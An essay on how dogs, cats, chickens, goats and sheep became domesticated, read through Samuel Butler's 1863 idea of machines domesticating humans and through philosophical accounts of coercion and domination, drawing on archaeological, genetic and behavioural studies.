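# What animal domestication reveals about control achieved without overt coercion

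## What domestication is, and what counts as coercion

In domestication, a population evolves to fit a life with, or around, another species, usually humans. Dogs, sheep, cattle, chickens and silkworms all went through some version of it within roughly the last 20,000 years. People, livestock and pets now make up 94% of the mass of all living mammals, according to *A universally applicable definition for domestication* by Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025). Much of this happened with little visible force, which is why people who think about powerful machines keep coming back to it.

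Samuel Butler compared humanity's future under machines to the domestication of animals in a letter published on 13 June 1863 in the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. The letter was headed "Darwin Among the Machines" and signed "Cellarius", and it survives in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). Butler, later a novelist, was then a young English sheep farmer who had read *On the Origin of Species* soon after it came out. His letter treats machines as a new kingdom of life that has developed from the lever to the giant steamship *Great Eastern* far faster than plants or animals ever changed. In this kingdom, usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. Butler predicted that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off than in his present wild state.

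He expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to build, feed and repair them, and to work up their remains into new machines. He thought people treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep well on the whole, and live off them in the same way. If every animal in Great Britain except man died, he wrote, and contact with other countries became impossible at the same moment, the loss of human life would be fearful, and machines without people would be as badly off or worse.

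The argument that machines will treat people kindly because they need them has two flaws, and Butler saw one of them. That kindness would end once machines could reproduce without help, and he granted that they might reach that point because people would be delighted to help them. He missed that needing a population doesn't guarantee good treatment for the individuals in it. People eat a great many broiler chickens, and breeders have selected those birds so strongly for growth and meat that, as Lord and colleagues note, they reproduce poorly unless someone manages their feed closely. Breeders have also given some dogs skeletal shapes that mean they rarely produce healthy pups without a vet.

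The letter ends by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once. Butler adds that anyone who objects that this is impossible proves that servitude has already begun and that people are "absolutely acquiescent" in it. Though comic, the letter suggests a usable test for servitude, which is whether a party could end the relationship, however the other side treats it. But the test is too broad. By Butler's own account, Britain in 1863 could not have done without its animals, yet no one would say the animals controlled Britain. Being unable to do without something shows dependence, and dependence can be mutual.

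Butler did not stick to the idea either. In July 1865 the same newspaper printed his "Lucubratio Ebria", in which he called it a mistake to "animalise" machines and treated them as extra limbs. His examples include the umbrella, the watch and the railway train, which he described as a giant foot that five hundred people can own together.

### Taming, breeding and change that nobody planned

Taming gets one animal used to people within its lifetime, with no inherited change. A person who grows used to a machine over a few years changes in a similar way, without evolving. *From Wild Animals to Domestic Pets, an Evolutionary View of Domestication* (Driscoll, Macdonald and O'Brien, 2009) gives examples that show how taming differs from domestication. A Spanish fighting bull is domestic but not at all tame, while a hand-raised cheetah can be quite tame but is still a wild animal. Asian elephants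 work for people and look domestic once they are used to it, but the paper classes them as wild because people do not control their breeding.

Domestic lines usually pass down tameness, meaning low fear of people and low aggression towards them, which is partly inherited. The fighting bull fits awkwardly with Driscoll and colleagues' definition of a domestic animal, which includes inherited tameness. Some older definitions did not separate inherited changes from acquired ones. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a 2025 scientific opinion on fur farming, cites a 1980s definition that counted the effects of an animal's own experiences alongside genetic change. The opinion sensibly leaves those effects out, because every captive animal shows them.

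Deliberate selection means choosing which animals breed in order to get a wanted trait. Unintended selection is inherited change that nobody aimed for, caused by how animals live or how people keep them. Darwin made nearly the same distinction, between "methodical" and "unconscious" selection. In unconscious selection, people change a breed by keeping the best animals and killing the worst, "without a thought for altering the breed".

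Selection can also happen without anyone choosing which plants or animals reproduce. Lord and colleagues cite an analysis of ancient grain sizes that attributes large cereal grains to competition among seedlings in the field, rather than to farmers who wanted bigger harvests. Something similar may be happening in American cities. *Tracking domestication signals across populations of North American raccoons* (Apostolov, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) used images from citizen-science collections and found that urban raccoons had shorter snouts than rural ones, a change often associated with domestic mammals. Photographs cannot show that the difference is inherited, so this is only a possible example.

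Driscoll and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong deliberate selection. Selection is weak when people only cull, as with a herd of deer, and the survivors still choose their own mates. It is strong when people arrange the matings, such as by breeding the sons of high-yielding cows with other high-yielding cows. Strong selection changes animals much faster and gives people far more control over them.

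### Three pathways

Researchers usually sort the histories of domestic animals into three pathways. In the commensal pathway, animals come to human settlements on their own for scraps, grain or the mice that eat the grain. ("Commensal" means one party gains and the other is neither better nor worse off.) The less fearful animals eat better and leave more young. The prey pathway starts with hunting. People who rely on a herd begin to manage it, perhaps by sparing the breeding females, and end up keeping and breeding it. In the directed pathway, people who already have the idea of domestic stock set out to capture a wild species for a purpose such as transport.

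The pathways differ mainly in how much intention they require. According to *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* (2020), the prey and directed pathways need deliberate behaviour by the domesticator that researchers have seen only in humans. The commensal pathway needs none, so biologists can look for it between a fish and an invertebrate, without human involvement. This pathway is the most relevant to Butler's worry, because a stronger party could end up with a dependent population without planning to.

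How a species entered domestication does not determine how people treat it later. An animal that first approached people for their rubbish can have descendants whose every mating a breeder arranges. Lord and colleagues warn against inferring the origin of the relationship from its present form. It is equally wrong to infer from a voluntary start that the relationship is voluntary now.

### The quarrel over the definition

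For a long time, nearly everybody assumed that domestication meant control. *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection" and their significance* (2026), a study of Darwin's vocabulary, describes how by the later eighteenth century writers had come to see domestication as human domination of nature. In the nineteenth century, the societies that moved useful species around the world made reproduction under human control the test of domestication, and many modern definitions keep that test.

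The archaeologist Melinda Zeder gives a softer definition in *Core questions in domestication research* (2015). She defines domestication as a mutualism, a relationship in which both sides gain and evolve together. Over generations, one species takes on a good deal of influence over another's reproduction and care in order to get a steadier supply of something it wants. This definition reverses the roles in Butler's letter. The machines would be the livestock, because people in his future still feed them, doctor them and see to their reproduction, "which branch of their economy will remain always in our hands".

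Lord and colleagues reject control as a criterion for domestication. Their best evidence is that between 76 and 83% of all dogs live outside direct human control, so a test based on control would exclude most dogs. They define domestication as the evolution of a nonhuman population in response to a human-made niche, meaning the food, shelter and dangers that human activity creates. A *domestic* population is one that cannot sustain itself outside that niche. Groups that leave it have more deaths than births and persist only if newcomers keep joining them. Under this definition, domestication doesn't require people to intend it or to want the animal around.

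Populations can be placed along a spectrum by how much they depend on people. At one end are the wolves of northern Canada, which thrive where there are hardly any people. Red foxes do well near people but would persist if people vanished. At the other end are populations that would die out without people. By this measure, bed bugs are probably domestic, because they are found only in human structures. Horses are not, because some herds sustain themselves without human help.

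Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, thinks these verdicts show the definition is wrong. He also has a stronger argument, which is that a population could meet the definition without evolving. Suppose some birds nest in tree holes, and people fell the old trees and put up nest boxes. The birds now depend on people, though their genes have not changed. Kohl would return to a definition closer to Darwin's, in which a domestic population supplies people with a service or resource and evolves towards supplying more of it.

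Kohl's objection looks right as a point about the word. Lord and colleagues more or less accept the consequence, though, and say that honey bees would become domestic if their natural nesting places disappeared. Whoever is right, the nest boxes show that a population can become dependent without changing itself if somebody removes the alternative.

Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, went through about fifty definitions, from Francis Galton's of 1865 to those in current dictionaries, and found nine recurring conditions:

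- the change is heritable
- it happens to a population
- it benefits people
- it benefits the other organism
- it involves particular traits
- it comes from intentional breeding
- one party controls the other
- somebody owns the organism
- it takes a certain length of time

They keep heritability and population scale and drop the other criteria, defining domestication as any change over time in a population's heritable traits that results from interactions with humans. This includes birds at a feeder, weeds that have become resistant to weedkiller, and game animals whose horns have shrunk because hunters shoot the ones with big horns. They would also like scholars to stop using the verb actively, and to say that wheat evolved traits of domestication rather than that people domesticated wheat.

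Kosovsky and colleagues objected in a 2026 comment that such a wide definition erases the difference between domesticated species and species that merely live alongside people. Spengler and Oliveira (2026), in *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, call this objection "largely correct" and do not seem bothered by it. They spend most of their reply on Lord and colleagues, whose scheme they find too complicated and who, in their view, have renamed what ecologists already call obligate and facultative mutualisms (ones that a species cannot, or can, live without). They also describe cats that lived deep in the forest in upstate New York when Spengler was growing up there. Coyotes have since recovered thanks to conservation, and cats are now rare in those woods, which raises the question of whether protecting coyotes domesticates cats.

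Kohl's objection is fair, but Lord and colleagues' definition is still useful because it leaves out control. If control were part of the definition, every domestic animal would be controlled by stipulation, and we couldn't investigate who controlled what in each case. We can answer Kohl by using "domestication" for the evolutionary change and "dependence" for being unable to live, or to do a task, without what another party supplies, since either can occur without the other.

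Lord and colleagues refuse to apply the word "domestication" to humans, since humans define the human-made niche and "cannot be more or less adapted to it". Their supplement, *Evolving around humans* by Lord, Larson and colleagues, lists 13 coined variants of the word with 38 definitions, several of which describe humans as self-domesticated. In the main paper, they object that such labels imply a judgement, with "more domestic" meaning more civilised to one writer and degenerate to another. Spengler and colleagues, by contrast, say that "even yourself" may count as domesticated. But their definition still requires the change to come from interactions with humans, so a machine cannot domesticate people on either view.

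Strictly, then, "AI is domesticating us" is false as biology, and it would be very hard to show even if biologists relaxed the definition. Lord and colleagues point out that selection in a species as long-lived as ours is extremely difficult to detect even over the whole 20,000 years of domestication, let alone over a few years of chatbot use. The separate parts of domestication could still carry over: attraction to food, selection of one party by another, dependence, and force. Each needs its own evidence in humans, and using the word "domestication" doesn't provide it.

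### Coercion and domination

In his essay "Coercion" (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick argues that, roughly, one person coerces another by threatening to make the consequences of a choice worse than they would otherwise have been, so that the other gives way. Telling a threat from an offer requires a baseline, because a threat would leave the person worse off than the baseline and an offer would leave them better off. Nozick took the baseline to be the normal and expected course of events, where "expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. These two meanings conflict in his hard case, in which an owner who beats his slave every day says he will skip tomorrow's beating in return for a favour. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how anyone should treat a person. Nozick used whichever baseline the person receiving the proposal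 would prefer, which makes this a threat.

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) describes a slave with a kindly master, who never whips or threatens him and on most days lets him do as he likes. The master does not coerce him, but could still interfere tomorrow on a whim, and nobody could stop it. A slave who knows this will watch the master's moods. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not that power is used.

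Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a master who was certain never to interfere would take very little of it away. That is reasonable if the master's kindness is guaranteed, but Butler's machines offer no such guarantee, since they are kind only for as long as they need people.

Neither Nozick nor Pettit was writing about animals. A sheep cannot weigh a conditional threat, but it can learn what a dog or a fence does. Coercion of animals therefore mostly means force and the learned fear of it. Domination applies to animals more easily, because it describes who holds power and does not require the weaker party to understand the arrangement.

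Lord and colleagues describe a study that ran camera traps for 4,000 nights in a Mediterranean forest with scattered farms. The cameras recorded cats only at farms still in use. Nobody pens these cats. They stay because the farms offer food and some safety from predators. But people decide where the farms are, and so they decide where cats can live. This gives them a lot of control without threats or violence. A farmer could also lock the barn, neuter a cat or drown her kittens. The law might forbid some of this, but the cat could do nothing about it. The cat therefore has a master, kind or at least indifferent, even though nobody coerces it.

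Dependence also shifts Nozick's baseline. A farmer who chased the first wildcat away from a grain store left it roughly as well off as before. The same act will probably kill a cat whose ancestors have lived off barns for thousands of years, in country where cats cannot survive without them, because it has nothing else to fall back on. A supplier who never threatens anyone can therefore gain the means to make a very serious threat just by supplying for long enough.

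### Five questions for every case

1. What attracted the animals? It may have been food, shelter or safety from predators. It may have been nothing, if people caught them.

2. Who controlled breeding? Possibly no one, with the niche favouring some animals over others. Possibly people who culled, or people who arranged every mating.

3. What force did people use, and on which animals? A calm herd is weak evidence of gentle treatment if its keepers ate the difficult ones first, because the survivors' descendants may never need a blow. Anthropologists still quarrel over whether herding rests on trust or on domination.

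4. Could they leave? Exit means a workable way to leave a relationship and manage without it, so an open gate is not enough. The answer can differ between one animal and its population: a single stray dog may starve where, over many generations, the ancestors of the dingo learned to live without people.

5. Why did people keep them? This is Butler's question, since his whole case for kind machines rests on their needing something from us. It has to include what became of the animals when people stopped needing it.

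## Dogs, cats and chickens: animals drawn to human settlements

The dog is the oldest domestic animal and the only one that lived with people before farming. It is the usual example of control that began with attraction. In the best-known account of its origin, the first wolves came to people for food, and nobody caught or penned them.

Ice Age hunters left bones and scraps around their camps, which were an easier and steadier source of food for wolves than live prey. Wolves that fled whenever somebody moved got little of it, and wolves that attacked people were probably killed. Wolves calm enough to keep eating with people nearby fed longest and raised the most pups, which inherited some of that calm. After enough generations, the camps had their own population of animals that tolerated people and lived largely on what they left. Most of this change came from natural selection, which people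 influenced by leaving food and occasionally killing a wolf.

In 2025 Elzinga, Kulwicki and colleagues set out the standard objections to the scavenging account in *Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs from wolves by natural and sexual selection*. Hunters may not have left enough scraps to feed a population of wolves. They may have killed any wolf that stayed nearby as a threat. And the change from wolf to dog may have needed more time than was available. The killing is an especially serious problem, because the boldness that got a wolf fed could also get it killed. The account works only if people spared the calm wolves while killing the dangerous ones, which would already be selection by people, even if nobody wanted a dog.

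### Pups, spare meat and hunting partners

In the main rival account, people took an active part from the start. Hunters carried wolf pups home, reared them by hand, probably killed the ones that never settled, and raised the next generation in the same way. In *How dogs came in from the cold*, Brown (2025) describes recent support for this "human-initiative model", which dates the start of domestication to around 36,000 years ago. Elzinga and colleagues doubt it because archaeologists have little evidence of pet-keeping from so long ago, and it is unclear why hunters would have fed an animal that competed with them for large prey.

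In 2021, Maria Lahtinen and colleagues proposed an explanation for how Ice Age hunters could have spared food for wolves in winter, when food was shortest. People can get only a limited share of their energy from protein, and game animals carried little fat in winter, so hunters would have had lean meat they could not use. Wolves can live on lean meat for months, so the hunters could have fed a few pups while giving up almost no food they could use themselves.

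Another idea is that people wanted help with hunting. This fits the last 15,000 years or so, when hunters shot arrows and could use an animal to track or fetch wounded prey. It fits the earlier period less well, because hunters then killed at close range.

Raising wolves doesn't necessarily lead to dogs, either. Rossini (2026), in *Por que humanos levaram dois lobos selvagens para uma ilha remota*, reports research on two wild wolves that people took to a remote Scandinavian island about 5,000 years ago. The hunters and fishers there seem to have lived alongside grey wolves without domesticating them. Hand-rearing changes a population only if the reared animals breed mostly with each other for many generations and somebody or something keeps them from rejoining the wild packs.

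These accounts differ about who had control at the beginning. If wolves came for scraps, people controlled very little, and the first dogs more or less joined them voluntarily. If hunters took pups from dens and killed the difficult ones, the relationship began with capture and force, however affectionate it was afterwards. Alex Capaldi, who worked on Elzinga's paper, says in the American Kennel Club's *Did dogs domesticate themselves* that all the processes probably played some role and that the question is which played the largest. How the wolf became tame is still an open question, according to Tierwelt's *Hunde in der Steinzeit* (November 2026).

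### Dates and places from ancient DNA

Until March 2026, the oldest dog confirmed from its nuclear genome was about 10,900 years old and came from Karelia, in north-western Russia. Two papers published that month in *Nature* moved the date back by almost 5,000 years. *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic* (Marsh, Scarsbrook et al., 2026) reports a dog from about 15,800 years ago at Pınarbaşı in Türkiye and another from about 14,300 years ago at Gough's Cave in England. *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe* (Bergström, Furtwängler et al., 2026) reports tests on 216 canid remains, 141 of which could be identified as dog or wolf. The oldest dog among them lived 14,200 years ago at Kesslerloch in Switzerland, where 62 other remains were wolf.

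DNA has not supported the much earlier dates proposed for the first dogs. Archaeologists had identified remains from Belgium, Czechia and Siberia, roughly 28,500 to 34,000 years old, as early dogs because of their shape, but Marsh and colleagues explain that the animals' genomes belong to extinct wolf populations. Bergström and colleagues found the same for a much younger canid from Goyet cave in Belgium, a small animal with red-stained bones and marks of human handling. Some of these wolves could still have been tame, because DNA identifies an animal's lineage but not its temperament. So domestication could have begun 36,000 years ago, but no confirmed dog remains support that date.

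Bergström and colleagues think that domestication began several thousand years before 14,200 years ago, because the Kesslerloch dog was already closer to later European dogs than to Asian ones, and such differences take time to build up. They could not determine where dogs were domesticated, or whether it happened more than once. The oldest dog bones come from Europe and its edges, yet dogs are genetically closer to Ice Age wolves from eastern Eurasia than to the wolves that lived in Europe at the time. The Kesslerloch dog shares ancestry with dogs worldwide, so Europe's early dogs did not come wholly from a separate domestication.

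Dogs were living with hunter-gatherers thousands of years before anyone in Europe farmed, so wolves cannot have turned into dogs on the rubbish heaps of farming villages, as is popularly believed. If wolves did become dogs by scavenging, they must have done so at hunters' camps, where there were probably fewer scraps and the people might move on.

By 15,000 years ago, dogs were already much more than animals that stayed near people. The dogs from Pınarbaşı and Gough's Cave are genetically closer to each other than to any other dogs, although the people at the two sites came from distinct populations. Marsh and colleagues conclude that human groups passed dogs to one another, sometimes without detectable interbreeding between the groups. Christian (2025), in *Paléogénomique*, also reports a genomic study that found dogs and people spread together across Eurasia.

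At Pınarbaşı, people buried puppies in the same area as their own dead. The chemistry of the puppies' bones suggests that their mothers ate fish. Since people there probably netted small freshwater fish, the dogs were eating either what people gave them or what people left behind. At Gough's Cave, people ate their dead and shaped skulls into cups, and they also bored a hole through a dog's jaw. A dog from Bonn-Oberkassel in Germany, about as old as the one at Gough's Cave, had survived an illness that would have killed it without long nursing. These finds are evidence of closeness between people and dogs, but they date from thousands of years after domestication likely began and fit either account of how it began.

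### Was there time?

Elzinga and colleagues built a computer simulation to test the objection about time. It follows about 500 wolves for 15,000 years in one-year steps. Each wolf has a tolerance of people, τ, between 0 (the wild end) and 1. The average starts at about 0.1.

In the model, a wolf can try once a year for food that people have left, and it succeeds with probability τ. If it fails, it can try once for wild food, succeeding with probability 1 − τ. If it gets neither, it starves. As long as food remains for both attempts, the chance of starving is τ(1 − τ), which is 25% when τ is 0.5 but only 9% when τ is 0.1 or 0.9. A wolf therefore does best by being either thoroughly wild or thoroughly at ease with people. More tolerant wolves also tend to get their turn at the human food sooner.

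Pups get a tolerance value somewhere between those of their parents, with a little noise, except that one pup in a hundred gets a random one. In the standard setting, human leavings either make up a steady 15% of all food or rise from nothing to 30% over the whole period. In half the runs, females accept as mates only males whose tolerance is within 0.2 of their own, and favour the closest. A run counted as a success if the population split into a wild group and a tolerant group that stayed distinct for at least 1,500 years.

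With the mating preference, 74.2% of runs split, after a median of 8,030 years, and no runs split without it. Across a wide range of settings, 6.7% of runs with the preference split. The amount of human food was among the settings that mattered most, which gives some support to the worry about scraps.

In the model, natural selection through food could produce a separate population of dogs when combined with mate choice, but not alone. Neither process requires a human plan. There was enough time for this to happen if wolves preferred mates about as tolerant as themselves, but nobody knows whether they did. Marsh and colleagues found that dogs have taken in almost no wolf ancestry in more than 15,000 years of sharing western Eurasia with wolves, apart from some early interbreeding in the Near East, whereas pigs and cattle in Europe interbred extensively with their wild relatives. A mating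 preference would explain the lack of wolf ancestry in dogs, but so would people keeping their dogs close and driving wolves away.

The model includes people's food scraps but not the people themselves. Because nobody in it kills bold wolves or feeds pups, it cannot test whether hunters would have tolerated the wolves' visits. It also assumes the central claim of the scavenging account, that calmer wolves get more of the scraps. It answers one objection, under one condition, but does not address the others.

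### Wolves keep trying and dogs look round

Dogs behave differently from wolves when they can't solve a problem. In *A Simple Reason for a Big Difference*, Miklósi, Kubinyi and colleagues (2003) compared dogs with wolves that people had raised in family homes from the fourth day of life, so that the wolves were as used to people as pets are. The animals learned to get meat by opening a bin or by pulling a rope out of a cage. Over six trials both species got faster, and the wolves did as well as the dogs. The experimenters then secretly fastened the lid or the rope and gave each animal two minutes to try.

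In the rope test, seven of nine dogs looked back at their owner, typically after about a minute, compared with two of seven wolves. In the bin test, five of seven dogs and two of seven wolves looked back. The researchers suggested that dogs inherit a readiness to look at human faces, and that all their other communication with people could build on it. The samples were small, but other teams have since found much the same pattern.

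In *When dogs look back*, Udell (2015) gave ten wolves and twenty dogs (ten pets and ten from shelters) up to two minutes to open a box. Eight wolves and one dog opened it. According to Science News Explores' *Wolves beat dogs at problem-solving test*, the wolves spent about 90% of the time working on the box, while the dogs touched it for 5% or less. When a person urged them on, the dogs tried harder and a few more succeeded. Udell wrote that the behaviour could suggest "generalized dependence on, or deference to, human action".

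The dogs hardly tried any harder when they were alone with the box, which fits that reading badly because no one was there to defer to. They may still have learned at home to leave containers alone, since pets get told off for helping themselves, or they may simply give up sooner than wolves.

Marshall-Pescini, Rao and colleagues (2017) tested that possibility in *The role of domestication and experience in 'looking back' towards humans*. The study included 15 wolves, 14 dogs raised in packs under the same conditions as the wolves, 19 pet dogs from Vienna and 11 free-ranging dogs from Indian streets. Each animal first overturned a container to get food, then had three minutes with a container that was screwed down. Every dog looked back at a person, and so did 11 of the 15 wolves. Three of the other four wolves worked on the container for more than 170 of the 180 seconds, which left them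 little time to look at anyone.

Among the animals that did look, persistence explained the timing better than species did. Both wolves and dogs looked early if they gave up early. Wolves also persisted longer than every group of dogs, and *Differences in persistence between dogs and wolves in an unsolvable task* found this difference even with no person present. The difference could well be inherited but unrelated to asking for help. An animal that lives on scraps gains little from struggling with one container for a long time when easier food may be available elsewhere, whereas a wolf that gives up early goes hungry.

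Upbringing also affects how animals respond to people. Udell, Dorey and Wynne (2010), in *What did domestication do to dogs*, argued that an animal responds to human signals if it has come to accept people as companions and has then learned that following the signals brings rewards. In line with this, Labradors raised in kennels look back later and for less time than pet Labradors, and dogs trained for agility contests look back more than untrained pets. In a pointing experiment, one of Miklósi's four wolves eventually followed a distant point correctly 80% of the time.

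But learning does not explain everything. The Indian street dogs had little experience of people helping them, yet they looked back as readily as the pets. The sample was friendly, however, because the researchers excluded dogs that were too wary to come near or would not eat. *Cooperative but Dependent*, a study of how dogs gaze at people during a difficult task, found that gazing also varies with the work people bred a dog's ancestors to do. That points to an inherited trait, though breeders may have added it long after the first dogs.

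A dog that looks round may not be asking for anything. Lazzaroni, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues (2020), in *Why do dogs look back at the human in an impossible task*, point out that in most of these studies the dog has just watched the experimenter refill the container, so it has a good reason to look at that person. They designed a version in which dogs never saw anyone handle the food and faced either a person, a life-size cardboard Han Solo, a plain piece of cardboard or nobody. They suggest that researchers may have read too much into the look. The experiments establish that dogs quit sooner than wolves and then tend to look at people, but not that dogs evolved to rely on people to solve their problems.

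### Dogs that belong to nobody

The better evidence for dependence comes from dogs without owners. Roughly four in five dogs live outside direct human control, and nobody decides when they eat, where they sleep or which of them mate. Large free-living populations thrive even where authorities cull and sterilise them intensively.

Lazzaroni and colleagues describe such dogs around Taghazout, on the Moroccan coast. The dogs feed mainly on human waste, and people sometimes hand them something. In two six-month field seasons, the researchers never saw anyone help a dog get food. The closest case was a man who rummaged in a bin the dogs couldn't get into and accidentally dropped some food, which they quickly ate.

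These dogs run their own lives, but they have food only because people live there and throw things away. A street dog can leave any particular person, street or village, but it usually can't leave people altogether. An animal can therefore depend on people without having an owner or a single supplier of food, and the people who feed it don't have to know they are doing so.

People have power over street dogs they never touch, just as they do over the cats that live only around working farms. But the power over street dogs is spread across thousands of households that have no common policy and mostly aren't thinking about dogs.

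### Cats and chickens

Mice that ate people's grain drew cats to human settlements. According to Lord and colleagues, about 98% of cats now belong to populations that need human surroundings, including many cats with no owner. In 2025 Marco De Martino, Claudio Ottoni and colleagues reported in *Science* that domestic cats arrived in Europe from North Africa only about 2,000 years ago. The usual account had been that they spread there with the first farmers, but the early cats the team sequenced from European sites were European wildcats. Domestic cats must have crossed the Mediterranean on ships, so by then people were moving them, intentionally or not.

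Shu-Jin Luo's group at Peking University found, also in 2025, that the small cats living around Chinese settlements from about 5,400 years ago were leopard cats, a different wild species. They stayed for some 3,500 years and then disappeared from the settlements, though the species still lives in the wild. Domestic cats arrived several centuries later by way of the Silk Road. Attraction to human food can start domestication, but it was not enough to domesticate leopard cats, even over thousands of years.

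Chickens show how far the purpose of keeping an animal can shift after it settles near people. Their wild ancestor, the red junglefowl, moved in when people began to grow rice on dry fields, though the farmers had not set out to attract it. Lord and colleagues report that chickens then took more than 500 years to become part of the human diet. By then they already lived among people, so nobody had to catch them in the forest. Today people raise nearly all chickens to eat. Neither the first farmers nor the first junglefowl in their fields could have agreed to this arrangement, because it did not exist yet. Dogs also took on new roles, such as herding sheep, that the hunters at Pınarbaşı had not planned.

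## Sheep, goats and cattle: how much force herding took

Hunters had been killing wild goats in the mountains of south-west Asia for tens of thousands of years before anyone kept them. Dogs and cats may have come to people for scraps and mice, but a wild goat had good reason to stay away. Herd animals are therefore the hardest case for the claim that domestication was mostly free of force.

### How archaeologists recognise a herd

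Hunters and herders who want meat kill different animals. A hunter who may never see the same goats again does best to kill the biggest, usually a grown male. A herder needs kids next year, and a few males can father all of them, so the herder kills most males young and keeps the females until they are past breeding. *Herded and hunted goat genomes from the dawn of domestication* (Daly, Mattiangeli and colleagues, 2021) reports that herders in the Zagros Mountains of western Iran still kill most males between 18 months and two years old.

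Archaeologists need the age and sex of each animal to find this pattern in old bones. They can estimate a young goat's age from its limb bones, whose ends are separate pieces that fuse to the shaft at known ages, from about 10 months at the elbow to about 36 months at the wrist. Zeder and Hesse (2000) used bone size to determine sex in *The Initial Domestication of Goats (Capra hircus) in the Zagros Mountains*. They measured the skeletons of 37 modern wild goats and found that males over a year old already had larger bones than fully grown females, so a large unfused bone comes from a male that died young.

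They applied this to 367 male and 783 female bones from Ganj Dareh, a village in the Iranian highlands about 10,000 years ago. Most of the males had died before adulthood, and the females had lived longer. In the latest figures from Daly and colleagues, people killed 60 to 70% of the males before the age of two and a half, while 60 to 70% of the females lived past it. Only about 20% of the goats lived past four, compared with nearly 70% at Asiab, a nearby hunting camp more than 1,000 years older.

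The Ganj Dareh goats were no smaller than wild goats and still had the long curved horns of wild goats. Archaeologists had earlier thought that the goats were smaller, and had taken this as a sign of domestication, because they left unfused bones out of their measurements. This removed most of the males, and the remaining goats were small because they were female. Daly's team also found no clear genetic trace of the selection that later shaped domestic goats. People were already deciding which goats lived to breed before the goats' bodies had changed in any way that researchers can now detect. These goats may have been calmer than wild ones, but bones do not show temperament, and there is no evidence that they were.

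### Did anyone herd them?

Halstead, Isaakidou and Makarouna (2024), in *The domestication of southwest Asian 'farmyard animals'*, accept the bone counts but doubt that they prove herding. Male goats leave their mothers at about a year old and are then easy prey, so ordinary hunting could produce many dead young males. Younger male kids still live alongside their sisters, and a hunter can hardly tell them apart at a distance. Their deaths are better evidence of a deliberate choice, because someone must have caught the whole group alive and sorted it.

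They think this happened at Ganj Dareh, but that the villagers then released most of the females. They estimate that only about 15% of the females whose bones were found in the village had lived past their third year, too few to keep the herd going. The missing breeding females probably died on the hills. On this view, the goats had owners but ran free.

The argument draws on recent practice in Greece. Owners of feral goats on Crete and nearby islands bait enclosures with fodder or, at the height of summer, with water. They keep the bigger male kids for slaughter and mark some females by clipping their ears before releasing them. On the Mani peninsula, farmers caught feral cattle by putting hay in stone pens and leaving the gate open for two or three days, until perhaps 25 or 30 had come in. The largest cattle jumped out until the farmers built pens too narrow for a run-up.

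The genetic evidence counts somewhat against free-running goats at Ganj Dareh. Most of the goats that Daly's team sequenced there and at a neighbouring site were already genetically distinct from local wild goats, which is hard to explain if the females spent their lives among wild males. But in both versions, people captured goats and killed young males. The versions differ in how much people supervised the goats for the rest of the year.

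Ganj Dareh was not typical either. *Spread of domestic animals across Neolithic western Anatolia* cites a survey of 78 bone collections by Benjamin Arbuckle and Levent Atici, who found that heavy culling of young males became widespread only after 7500 BC. Before that, people seem to have tried many ways of keeping sheep and goats.

### Penned inside the village

Aşıklı Höyük, a settlement mound in central Turkey, has better evidence of confinement. People lived there for about 1,000 years from around 8400 BC. Over that time, the share of sheep and goats among the animal remains rose from about 26% to as much as 92%. In the earliest level, about 60% of the male pelvises came from animals that died in their first year, compared with about 15% of the female pelvises.

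*A forager-herder trade-off, from broad-spectrum hunting to sheep management at Aşıklı Höyük* (Stiner, Buitenhuis and colleagues, 2014) reported layers of dung between the houses and concluded that people held animals captive inside the settlement by 8200 BC. *Urine salts elucidate Early Neolithic animal management at Aşıklı Höyük, Turkey* (Abell, Quade and colleagues, 2019) then estimated the scale of this captivity from urine. The team measured soluble salts in 113 samples from the mound and the soil beneath it, and subtracted what building mud, wood ash and 10,000 years of rain could have supplied. That left about 95% of the chloride, 88% of the nitrate and 25% of the sodium unexplained. The leftover salts were in roughly the proportions found in urine, and the nitrogen was unusually rich in its heavier isotope, as it is under modern feedlots.

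Salt levels rose 10- to 1,000-fold between the earliest layer and the one that began around 8000 BC. Dividing the leftover salt by the amount one body produces gave an average of about 1,790 people and animals on the mound at any time, give or take 510. The method cannot separate human urine from sheep urine, so it gives no count of the flock. The evidence for penning is the salts together with the dung, the remains of wattle-and-daub corrals and the animals' diseased joints.

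*An endemic pathway to sheep and goat domestication at Aşikli Hoyuk* (Stiner, Munro and colleagues, 2022) divides domestication at the site into three stages. At first, villagers caught wild lambs and kids and raised them for a few months before eating them. Later, some animals bred on site, but villagers still caught wild young. Finally, the village had a large, self-sustaining herd. Halstead and colleagues doubt the first stage, because newborn lambs need milk and villagers would have had to catch their mothers too.

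Captivity was hard on the early animals. Besides the joint disease, archaeologists have found many miscarried lambs and kids. "Confinement is taking quite a toll on these animals," Mary Stiner says in Popular Science's *Humans probably didn’t mean to tame sheep and goats*. By the last centuries of the village, joint disease was rarer, the flocks grazed outside, and herding involved much less visible force than it had 800 years earlier. The villagers had learned to look after sheep, and the sheep themselves may also have become easier to manage.

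### The means of control

Herders combine several means of control, and many of them do more than one job.

| Means | Force on the individual | Effect on breeding | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pens and fences | Stop it leaving | Can keep wild males out | Protect it from predators |
| Fodder, water and salt | None, unless they bait a trap | Little direct effect | Keep it fed and nearby |
| Castration | One painful operation | Removes a male for good | None |
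| Taking young from their mothers | Breaks the bond for both | Mother may be fit to mate sooner | Hand-feeding replaces her milk |
| Killing young males | Death | Removes most males | None |
| Killing escapers | Death | Removes restless animals | None |

Pens are the most ambiguous case because they both confined sheep and protected them. Leopards, bears and wolves lived around Aşıklı Höyük, and the villagers had few or no guard dogs, so a sheep left out at night might well have died.

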